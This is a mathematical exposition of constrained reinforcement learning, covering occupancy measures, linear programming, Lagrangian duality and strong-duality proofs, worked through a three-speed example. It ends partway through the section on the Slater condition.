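# Lagrangian and saddle-point methods for constrained reinforcement learning, and subgradients with respect to the reward

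## Constrained decision problems and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize the reward it collects over many steps. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep one or more expected costs, such as energy use or collisions, within stated limits. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A widely used solution is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted sum of the costs from the reward and raises each cost's weight while that cost exceeds its limit.

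The theory behind that method uses a change of variables, describing a policy by how often it visits each situation instead of by what it does there. Rewards and costs are then linear in these visit frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear programme.

### States, policies, costs and budgets

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The first state comes from a starting distribution $\mu$. At each step $t$ the agent sees the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$.

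A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history and may be random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state $s$ and chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that always chooses the same action in the same state.

Later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead carries the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The discounted return is the weighted sum. Since the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into an average reward per step, and it is convenient to build that factor into the notation:

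$$J_r(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

A cost $c(s,a)$ works in the same way and gives $J_c(\pi)$. The budget $b$ is the largest expected cost allowed, on the same per-step scale. The CMDP is then the problem

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b,$$

with one such inequality for each cost if there are several. A policy that meets them all is feasible. (Many authors write their constraints as "utility at least so much"; flipping the sign of the utility and of the threshold gives the form above.)

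Most of what follows uses a small example with one state, where the agent picks one of three speeds at every step. The budget is 2.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 10 | 4 |
| medium | 6 | 1 |
| slow | 0 | 0 |

Always going fast exceeds the budget. Always going medium earns 6 at a cost of 1, which makes it the best feasible deterministic policy, but it uses only half the budget. An agent that goes fast a third of the time and medium two thirds of the time earns $\tfrac13\cdot 10+\tfrac23\cdot 6=\tfrac{22}{3}$, or about 7.33, at a cost of 2, which is the full budget. No feasible policy does better, as the geometry below shows.

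### Why a budget and not a penalty

A budget on collisions is in the units of the cost itself, so anyone can check whether the trained system meets it and see when somebody relaxes it. An engineer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each collision from the reward and train as usual, but the penalty is hard to choose. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own. It sets an exchange rate between quantities in different units, and the resulting cost level is known only after training. In their example, where at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero, a bisection search over the coefficient took seven full training runs.

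Results can also be sensitive to the exchange rate between reward and cost. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam and colleagues (2017) trained agents with fixed penalties on a simulated locomotion task called Ant-Circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the agents collected reward but incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 they avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

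Good penalty weights quickly become harder to find as requirements are added. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker requirement alone, agents met it at every weight, and many also did well at the task. With two requirements, 2 of 49 runs produced a policy that met both and did well at the task. With all three, none of 343 runs did. The grid is coarse, so good weights for all three may still exist, but each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

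Choosing a budget can be difficult. Roy and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers first trained an unconstrained agent just to find the typical range of costs. They instead suggest costs that equal 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise. The budget is then a frequency, such as "on forbidden terrain at most 1% of the time", which a designer can state without a preliminary run. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties rather than budgets when the unwanted quantity is a soft preference and nobody has a level in mind that the system must meet.

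### Occupancy measures

Fix the starting distribution $\mu$. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The occupancy measure $d_\pi$ gives the discounted share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair. Its values are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. Then $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the last state-action pair before the process stops is $(s,a)$.

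The point of the definition appears when one writes out the return and changes the order of summation:

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)\Big)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a) = d_\pi\cdot r .$$

So the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$ is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward. Likewise, $J_c(\pi)=d_\pi\cdot c$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward and every cost, even if they behave differently from step to step.

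Which lists of numbers can occur as occupancy measures? Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere: either the process started there or it arrived from another pair on the step before. Separating the term $t=0$ from the rest of the sum turns this into an equation for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a'), \qquad d\ge 0.$$

These are the flow equations. Adding them up over all states shows that the entries of $d$ must sum to 1, so this doesn't need to be a separate constraint. For long-run average rewards, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equations without the starting term or $\gamma$, and the separate constraint is then needed.

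To get back from an occupancy measure to a policy, divide the time spent on each action by the time spent in the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')},$$

with any choice at all in states where $d$ puts no weight.

This formula also settles whether an agent with a budget needs a memory. One might think so, since an agent that remembers its past spending could economise later. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the short proof that it does not. Take any policy, with or without memory, compute its occupancy measure $d$, and read off the stationary policy $\pi'$ by the formula above. Write $x(s)$ for the total share of time in state $s$ and $P_{\pi'}$ for the transition probabilities when the agent follows $\pi'$. The flow equations become

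$$x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'} x(s')\,P_{\pi'}(s\mid s').$$

Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, this linear system has exactly one solution. The state shares of the original policy and of $\pi'$ both solve it, so they are equal. Both policies also divide each state's share among the actions in the same proportions, so their occupancy measures are equal. Therefore, for any policy with memory, some stationary policy achieves the same expected reward and costs. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the same equivalence for a much wider class of state spaces, including continuous ones.

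If we start the argument from any non-negative solution $d$ of the flow equations instead of a policy, we find that $d$ is the occupancy measure of the policy derived from it. The non-negative solutions of the flow equations are therefore exactly the possible occupancy measures.

### The polytope and the linear programme

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc does but a crescent does not. Let $K$ be the set of all occupancy measures. Linear equations and inequalities define $K$, and the entries of each measure lie between 0 and 1, so $K$ is a convex polytope, which generalizes a convex polygon to any number of dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives its dimension as $|S|(|A|-1)$, the number of state-action pairs minus one flow equation per state. The corners of $K$ are the occupancy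 measures of the deterministic policies. The example with three speeds has one state, so $d$ is the list of three action probabilities, and $K$ is a triangle with corners fast, medium and slow.

The midpoint of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of an agent that tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then follows one policy or the other throughout. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities state by state generally gives a different occupancy measure. Suppose a reward lies behind two successive gates, and one policy opens both while the other opens neither. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose between them reaches the reward half the time, whereas one that opens each gate with probability one half reaches it a quarter of the time. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as the single coin toss opens the first gate with probability one half and always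 opens the second, because a coin-tossing agent that reaches the second gate must be following the policy that opens both.

If the agent opens the gates with probabilities $p$ and $q$, its return is proportional to $pq$, which is neither linear nor concave in the policy, but the problem is linear in the occupancy measure $d$. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that when a policy depends on adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, the convex geometry of the occupancy measures carries over to the parameters only in part.

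In the new variables the CMDP reads

$$\max_{d\in K}\; d\cdot r \quad\text{subject to}\quad d\cdot c\le b.$$

The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear programme, with one unknown for each state-action pair. Without the budget constraint, it is the ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In that case, the corners of the feasible polytope correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at at least one corner, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

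The budget slices a piece off the polytope, and new corners appear where the cut crosses an edge. In the triangle of speeds, the cut runs through all the points where the expected cost is exactly 2. It crosses the edge from fast to medium at one third fast, and the edge from fast to slow at one half fast. Four corners remain:

| Corner of the feasible set | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 0 | 0 |
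| medium | 6 | 1 |
| ½ fast, ½ slow | 5 | 2 |
| ⅓ fast, ⅔ medium | 22/3 | 2 |

The last has the highest reward, and so it is the optimum.

The optimum uses the entire budget here because of a general result. Fan and colleagues prove that if every policy that would be optimal without the budget exceeds it, then every optimal policy with the budget uses all of it. If some constrained optimum $d^*$ had budget to spare, we could move a short way along the segment from $d^*$ towards an unconstrained optimum. The new point would stay inside $K$ because $K$ is convex, the spare budget would cover the small increase in cost, and the reward would rise in proportion to the distance moved. This contradicts the optimality of $d^*$.

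If the transition probabilities $P$ are known and there are few states, a standard solver can solve the linear programme. The reward and all the costs must share one discount factor, because the programme uses a single $d$ for all of them. The number of states is a larger obstacle, since a robot with cameras or a language model has far too many to list. $P$ is also usually unknown. The Lagrangian method uses the geometry of $K$ only in its analysis and computes with policies that ordinary reinforcement learning can train.

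### Why an optimal policy may have to randomise

The best point in the example lies on an edge of the triangle, away from the corners, so the agent has to randomise. A CMDP with few budgets requires little randomising. With $m$ budgets, some optimum sits at a corner of the sliced polytope, which lies on a face of $K$ of dimension at most $m$. This optimum is therefore a mixture of at most $m+1$ corners of that face, each of which corresponds to a deterministic policy. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, proved that some optimal stationary policy uses at most $m$ more actions than a deterministic one. For example, a problem with a thousand states and one budget has an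 optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) replaces the number of constraints with the number of linearly independent constraints among those the optimum meets with equality.

An agent that randomizes once at the start and an agent that randomizes at every step can have the same occupancy measure but produce very different runs. In the example, the agent that randomizes once goes fast forever in a third of all runs, at a cost of 4 per step, which is twice the budget. The agent that randomizes at every step has the same expected cost of 2, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The CMDP treats the two agents as equal because its budget applies to an average over runs,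 but they are not equal for anyone who cares about the worst run.

Ordinary MDPs also have a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, but this can fail once there is a budget. Szepesvári gives a counterexample with two states, left and right. From the left state the agent can stay, for reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it can only stay, for reward 1 and cost −1, which can offset the cost of moving right. The budget is 0, and setting $\gamma=0$ keeps the arithmetic short because only the first step counts.

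Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. The expected reward is $\beta(1-p)+(1-\beta)$ and the expected cost is $\beta(1-p)-(1-\beta)$. Reward falls as $p$ rises, so the agent wants the smallest $p$ that keeps the cost at or below zero. For $\beta$ above one half this is

$$p^* = \frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}.$$

The agent should stay a third of the time when $\beta=0.6$, two thirds of the time when $\beta=0.75$, and always when $\beta=1$. Even when it has started on the left, what it should do there depends on how often it starts on the right. This is because the budget limits only the total, so starts on the left can use the slack from starts on the right.

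The same example shows how much reward can be lost by using only deterministic policies. For $1/2 < \beta < 1$, always moving exceeds the budget, so the best deterministic policy always stays and earns $1-\beta$, half of the $2(1-\beta)$ earned by the randomising policy. As $\beta$ decreases towards one half, the loss approaches one half, which is then the full gap between the best and worst policies in the problem. Randomisation is still unwelcome in some settings. Szepesvári mentions websites and self-driving cars, where random decisions are hard to explain or take responsibility for. Deterministic policies are an option there, although finding the best one under a budget is computationally hard.

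Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal captures all that we mean by goals and purposes. CMDPs are a counterexample if the hypothesis is taken literally and the states and actions are left unchanged, because CMDPs can require randomised policies. Any single reward $r(s,a)$ has a deterministic optimal policy, so no reward, even one that includes a fixed penalty, can make the mixture of one third fast and two thirds medium the only optimal policy. At most, the mixture can tie with other policies. Zahavy and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family of problems, in which the objective is any convex function of the occupancy measure. The hypothesis could still be defended in a weaker form, as advice about which problems to study first, and Szepesvári reads it partly that way.

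### Convex functions and subgradients

Finding the right Lagrange multiplier for a constraint means minimising a function that has kinks, where ordinary derivatives do not exist. Two definitions handle these points.

A function $f$ is convex if, for any points $x$ and $y$ and any $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\theta x+(1-\theta)y)\le \theta f(x)+(1-\theta)f(y).$$

The chord between any two points on the graph of a convex function never lies below the graph, as with a bowl. A function is concave if its negative is convex. Linear functions are both convex and concave, and the maximum of any collection of linear functions is convex.

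A subgradient of a convex function $f$ at a point $x$ is a vector $g$ for which

$$f(y)\ge f(x)+g\cdot(y-x)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

A subgradient of $f$ at $x$ is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph at $x$ and lies nowhere above it. Where $f$ is smooth, the only such line is the tangent, so the subgradient is the ordinary gradient. At a kink there are many such lines. For example, let $f(x)=\max(0,\,x-2)$ be the amount by which a cost $x$ exceeds the budget of 2. The only subgradient is 0 below 2 and 1 above 2. At exactly 2, a line through the corner of the graph with any slope from 0 to 1 stays on or below the graph, so every number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient. Since 0 is one of them, we can set $g=0$ in the subgradient inequality at $x=2$ to get $f(y)\ge f(2)$ for every $y$, which shows that $x=2$ is a minimum.

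## The Lagrangian and the proof that the duality gap is zero

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit on cost with a penalty of $\lambda$ units of reward for each unit of cost. If $\lambda$ is too low, the best policy exceeds the limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up reward it could have earned within the limit. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, there is always a $\lambda$ for which the optimal value of the penalized problem, plus $\lambda$ times the limit, equals the optimal value of the constrained problem. This follows from linear-programming duality, and also because an agent can mix any two policies.

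The price $\lambda\ge 0$ is the multiplier. The Lagrangian is the reward minus the price of whatever the policy spends beyond the budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

If a policy spends less than the budget, the second term is a credit at the same price.

### The penalised reward

Expected returns are linear in the reward, so $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ under the single reward $r-\lambda c$. The Lagrangian is therefore

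$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)+\lambda b .$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so for a fixed multiplier, maximising the Lagrangian is an unconstrained reinforcement learning problem with the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. Any standard algorithm can be used to solve it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) suggests policy-gradient and actor-critic methods. A policy that attains the maximum is called a best-response policy. With several costs, each has its own multiplier, and the penalised reward is $r-\sum_i\lambda_i c_i$.

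The budget can also go into the reward. On the per-step scale, the discount weights add up to 1, so the reward $r-\lambda(c-b)$ has a return of exactly $L(\pi,\lambda)$. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measures returns as plain discounted sums, so it multiplies the threshold by $1-\gamma$ when including it in the reward.

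An engineer who subtracts a fixed penalty for each collision solves this problem for one value of $\lambda$. The table below gives the results for different values of $\lambda$ in the example with three speeds and a budget of 2. The last column is the penalised reward of the best response plus $2\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | fast: $10-4\lambda$ | medium: $6-\lambda$ | slow: 0 | Best response | Largest Lagrangian |
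|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | fast | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | fast | 8 |
| 4/3 | 14/3 | 14/3 | 0 | fast, medium or any mixture of them | 22/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | medium | 8 |
| 7 | −18 | −1 | 0 | slow | 14 |

The best response is fast for multipliers up to 4/3, medium from there to 6, and slow above 6. As the multiplier passes 4/3, the expected cost drops from 4 to 1, going from above the budget of 2 to below it. An engineer raising the multiplier by hand would see the agent switch from using twice the budget to using half of it.

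### Weak duality and the dual problem

The dual function is the best value of the Lagrangian over all policies:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Take any feasible policy $\pi$ and any $\lambda\ge0$. Since $b-J_c(\pi)$ is not negative,

$$J_r(\pi)\;\le\; J_r(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(b-J_c(\pi)\big)\;=\;L(\pi,\lambda)\;\le\; D(\lambda).$$

So $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy for any multiplier $\lambda$, a result called weak duality. The argument uses no property of Markov decision processes and also holds for a restricted class of policies, such as those a given neural network can represent, though the duality gap may then be positive.

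Weak duality lets us bound how far a feasible policy is from optimal without knowing the optimum. At $\lambda=1$ the table gives $D(1)=8$, so no feasible policy earns more than 8, and always going medium, which earns 6, is at most 2 short of the best. Here $D(1)$ must be the true maximum of the Lagrangian over policies, so if the learning algorithm may have stopped up to $\delta$ short of it, we must add $\delta$ to the value it found.

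The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0} D(\lambda).$$

The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best constrained reward. In the example,

$$D(\lambda)=\max\,(10-2\lambda,\;\;6+\lambda,\;\;2\lambda),$$

with one line for each speed. The function falls with slope −2 until $\lambda=4/3$, then rises with slope 1 until $\lambda=6$ and with slope 2 from there on. Its minimum is $22/3$ at $\lambda^*=4/3$. The best constrained reward is also $22/3$, so here the gap is zero.

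For a fixed policy, $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is affine in $\lambda$. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the maximum of these affine functions over policies, so it is convex even when the return is a complicated function of the policy. It has one variable per cost, while a policy may have millions of parameters. However, $D$ is hard to evaluate, because computing it at a single $\lambda$ requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

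### Saddle points and complementary slackness

The constrained problem can be written as a game. One player picks a policy to make the Lagrangian large, and an opponent then picks $\lambda\ge0$ to make it small. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $J_r(\pi)$. If the policy overspends, the opponent can push the Lagrangian down without limit by raising $\lambda$. The first player therefore has to stay within the budget, and the value of the game is the best constrained reward:

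$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge0} L(\pi,\lambda)\;=\;\max_\pi\big\{J_r(\pi): J_c(\pi)\le b\big\}.$$

For an infeasible policy, the inner minimum is $-\infty$. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* introduces multipliers in this way, with the opposite signs. In the dual problem the order of play is reversed: the opponent chooses the multipliers first, and the other player responds with a policy. Moving second is never a disadvantage, which is weak duality again, and strong duality means that the order does not affect the value of the game.

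A saddle point is a pair $(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

$$L(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)\;\le\; L(\pi^*,\lambda)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every }\lambda\ge0.$$

Suppose that the duality gap is zero, that $\pi^*$ solves the constrained problem and that $\lambda^*$ minimises $D$. Then

$$J_r(\pi^*)=D(\lambda^*)\;\ge\; L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)=J_r(\pi^*)+\lambda^*\big(b-J_c(\pi^*)\big)\;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*).$$

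The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities are equalities. From the first, $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\lambda^*$. From the second,

$$\lambda^*\big(b-J_c(\pi^*)\big)=0 .$$

This is complementary slackness, which means the multiplier is zero if $J_c(\pi^*)$ is strictly under the budget $b$. The pair is also a saddle point, because $L(\pi^*,\lambda)=J_r(\pi^*)+\lambda(b-J_c(\pi^*))$ is never below $J_r(\pi^*)$.

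The converse does not require convexity. If $(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$ is a saddle point, then $\pi^*$ must be feasible, since otherwise a larger $\lambda$ would lower $L(\pi^*,\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda=0$ in the right-hand inequality gives $\lambda^*(b-J_c(\pi^*))\le0$. Neither factor is negative, so the product is zero and $J_r(\pi^*)=L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)=D(\lambda^*)$. No feasible policy has a return above $D(\lambda^*)$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

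In the example with a budget of 2, the optimal policy uses the whole budget and the multiplier is positive. With a budget of 5, the agent can always go fast and have 1 unit left over, so the multiplier must be zero. With a budget of exactly 4, always going fast uses the whole budget, but zero is still an optimal multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) states the condition using the dual function $D$, with extra terms added to make it smooth. At the minimum of this smoothed function, the slope is at least zero, and the multiplier times the slope is zero.

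Even with a zero gap, a saddle point exists only if the primal and dual problems both attain their optima. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of minimising $e^{-x}$ subject to $x\ge0$. Both optimal values are 0, but no finite $x$ attains the minimum, so there is no saddle point. In a finite CMDP the polytope $K$ of occupancy measures is closed and bounded, so some feasible policy attains the best reward. That policy is a best response to $\lambda^*$, but at $\lambda^*=4/3$ always going fast is also a best response, and it exceeds the budget. Finding a feasible policy from the multiplier therefore requires a further step.

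### Strong duality from linear programming

The CMDP is a linear programme in the occupancy measure $d$, and every linear programme has a dual. The standard duality theorem for convex optimisation does not apply directly to policies, because returns need not be concave in the policy, as in the example with two gates.

To form it, introduce one unknown $V(s)$ for the flow equation of each state $s$, and one unknown $\lambda\ge0$ for the budget. The dual is

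$$\min_{V,\;\lambda\ge0}\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)+\lambda b$$

subject to

$$V(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\qquad\text{for all } s,a.$$

For fixed $\lambda$, the constraints require $V(s)$ to be at least the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$ for any action $a$ plus the discounted expected value of $V$ at the next state. The smallest $V$ that satisfies them all is the optimal value function for the penalised reward. Averaging it over the starting distribution and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives $\max_\pi J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)$. Adding $\lambda b$ gives the objective, which therefore equals $D(\lambda)$. The dual of the linear programme is thus the Lagrangian dual problem with the maximisation over policies written as inequalities.

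The strong duality theorem of linear programming completes the proof. If a linear programme has a feasible point and a finite optimal value, it and its dual both attain their optima, and the two values are equal. Every pair of optimal solutions also satisfies complementary slackness. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) uses the theorem to draw the same conclusions about a linear programme with one constraint per sampled state-action pair. The optimal value of a CMDP is finite because $K$ is bounded. A finite CMDP with at least one feasible policy therefore has a duality gap of zero and an optimal multiplier.

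These results go back to Eitan Altman. His 1999 book treats the discounted problem by linear programming and by Lagrangians. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, extended the approach to countably many states and to total expected cost, of which discounted cost is a special case. He derived a dual linear programme and showed that there is no duality gap under suitable conditions. *The Linear Program approach in multi-chain Markov Decision Process revisited* derives the linear programme for several constraints from an unconstrained Lagrangian problem.

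The proof needs linearity in $d$. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a gap can appear when the constraint limits the highest single cost along a run, which is not linear in $d$. The proof depends less on the set of occupancy measures being convex, as Yu, Baek and Lee found for long-run average rewards in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026). They study problems where some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. In these problems, the occupancy measures of stationary policies may form a non-convex set, but that set is a polytope missing only some boundary points, none of which are corners.

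That is enough for strong duality. Policies can come arbitrarily close to the best constrained value on the full polytope because the set they can reach includes its interior. For any fixed multiplier, the best response on the full polytope lies at a corner, and the set includes the corners too. The primal and dual optimal values are therefore the same as in the linear programme over the full polytope, where they are equal. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to problems with several groups of states that the agent cannot move between.

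### Strong duality from mixing policies

Paternain and colleagues prove strong duality by a different route, which also covers continuous states and actions. They assume bounded rewards and the Slater condition, which requires some policy to meet every constraint with room to spare. Their argument follows the best constrained reward as the budget changes. Write

$$J^*(b)=\max_\pi\big\{J_r(\pi): J_c(\pi)\le b\big\},$$

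and set it to $-\infty$ if no policy meets the budget. (They call this the perturbation function and write it in terms of changes to the threshold.) A larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so $J^*$ never decreases.

The key step is that $J^*$ is concave. Take two budgets $b_1$ and $b_2$, with optimal policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. An agent that chooses between them once at the start, taking $\pi_1$ with probability $\theta$, has the occupancy measure $\theta d_{\pi_1}+(1-\theta)d_{\pi_2}$. Its expected cost is at most $\theta b_1+(1-\theta)b_2$, and its expected reward is $\theta J^*(b_1)+(1-\theta)J^*(b_2)$. The best policy for the budget $\theta b_1+(1-\theta)b_2$ earns at least as much, so

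$$J^*\big(\theta b_1+(1-\theta)b_2\big)\;\ge\;\theta J^*(b_1)+(1-\theta)J^*(b_2).$$

If either budget is impossible to meet, the right-hand side is $-\infty$ and there is nothing to prove.

Paternain and colleagues then cite a general theorem that the gap is zero if $J^*$ is concave and the Slater condition holds. With one cost the reason is short. By the Slater condition, some policy would still be feasible if the budget were slightly smaller, so $J^*$ is finite on both sides of $b$. A concave function has a line through such a point that lies nowhere below its graph. Let $\lambda^*$ be the slope of this line, which is not negative because $J^*$ never decreases. Then for every budget $b'$,

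$$J^*(b')\;\le\; J^*(b)+\lambda^*(b'-b).$$

Now take any policy $\pi$, feasible or not, and let $b'$ be its own cost $J_c(\pi)$. The policy is feasible for that budget, so $J_r(\pi)\le J^*(J_c(\pi))$ and therefore

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big)\;\le\; J^*(b).$$

The left-hand side is $L(\pi,\lambda^*)$. Since the inequality holds for every policy, $D(\lambda^*)\le J^*(b)$. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so $D(\lambda^*)=J^*(b)$.

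We can see the same argument in a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Every policy is a point, and mixing policies makes the set of points convex. In the example, this set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 6) and (4, 10). For each $\lambda$, $D(\lambda)$ is the height at cost 2 of the lowest line with slope $\lambda$ that has no point of the triangle above it. When $\lambda=4/3$, this line runs along the edge from medium to fast, so its height at cost 2 is the best constrained reward.

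The graph also shows that the proof only requires the set of attainable cost–reward pairs to be convex. Rozada and colleagues use this for deterministic policies in continuous state spaces. They show that if no single state ever has positive probability, deterministic policies attain the same pairs as the full set of policies. The gap is then zero even without randomisation.

Paternain and colleagues also measured the duality gap in a small simulation. An agent on a grid had to cross a river to reach a goal. The more direct of two bridges was unsafe, and the constraint required the agent to avoid it with 99% probability. They updated the multiplier step by step. When they computed each best response exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap fell almost to zero. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. The agent learned to use the safe bridge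 in both cases. The theorem already guarantees a zero gap, so the simulation mainly tests how closely an inexact method can approach it.

### The multiplier as the price of budget

The proof finds $\lambda^*$ as the slope of a line that touches $J^*$ from above. Conversely, every optimal multiplier is such a slope. The budget enters the Lagrangian only through the term $\lambda b$, so changing it from $b$ to $b'$ raises the dual function at $\lambda^*$ by $\lambda^*(b'-b)$. By weak duality for the new budget,

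$$J^*(b')\;\le\; D(\lambda^*)+\lambda^*(b'-b)\;=\;J^*(b)+\lambda^*(b'-b).$$

Where $J^*$ is smooth, $\lambda^*$ is therefore its derivative, the extra reward per extra unit of budget. Economists call such a rate a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* applies the term to constrained reinforcement learning. In the example,

| Budget | Best reward $J^*(b)$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
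| 0 to 1 | $6b$ | 6 |
| 1 to 4 | $6+\tfrac43(b-1)$ | 4/3 |
| above 4 | 10 | 0 |

At $b=2$ the slope is $4/3$, the multiplier that minimises $D$. Raising the budget to 2.3 would add 0.4 to the reward. The slope is only valid locally, and because $J^*$ is concave, extrapolating from it never underestimates the reward. Extrapolating to a budget of 5 gives a reward of about 11.3, but no policy earns more than 10.

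The optimal multiplier is not unique at a kink. With a budget of 1, the last unit of budget added 6 to the reward and the next would add only 4/3, so every multiplier from 4/3 to 6 is optimal. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses the same rule for a problem with a confidence constraint, where any slope between the left and right derivatives can serve as the multiplier. Different budgets can also share a multiplier, as all budgets strictly between 1 and 4 do here, with the single value 4/3. Paternain and colleagues conclude from the zero gap that penalties and budgets trace out the same trade-offs between objectives, but they add that the relation is not simple. In the example, a designer who wants a cost of 2 would need the same penalty as one who wants a cost of 3.

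### What the Slater condition adds

In a finite CMDP the duality gap is zero even without the Slater condition. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) note in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that general convex problems need a strictly feasible point for strong duality, but problems with linear constraints on a polytope do not. The theorem of Yu and colleagues likewise assumes only that some policy is feasible. The Slater condition is still useful in these problems because it keeps the optimal multipliers within a known range.

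If the budget in the example is 0, always going slow is the only feasible policy, and it has no slack. The dual function is $\max(10-4\lambda,\;6-\lambda,\;0)$, whose minimum of 0 equals the best constrained reward. Every $\lambda\ge6$ attains this minimum, so optimal multipliers exist but have no upper limit.

Now let $\bar\pi$ be a strictly feasible policy, with slack $b-J_c(\bar\pi)>0$. The dual function is at least as large as the Lagrangian of any one policy, so by strong duality

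$$J^*(b)=D(\lambda^*)\;\ge\; L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*)=J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\big(b-J_c(\bar\pi)\big),$$

and therefore

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J^*(b)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{b-J_c(\bar\pi)} .$$

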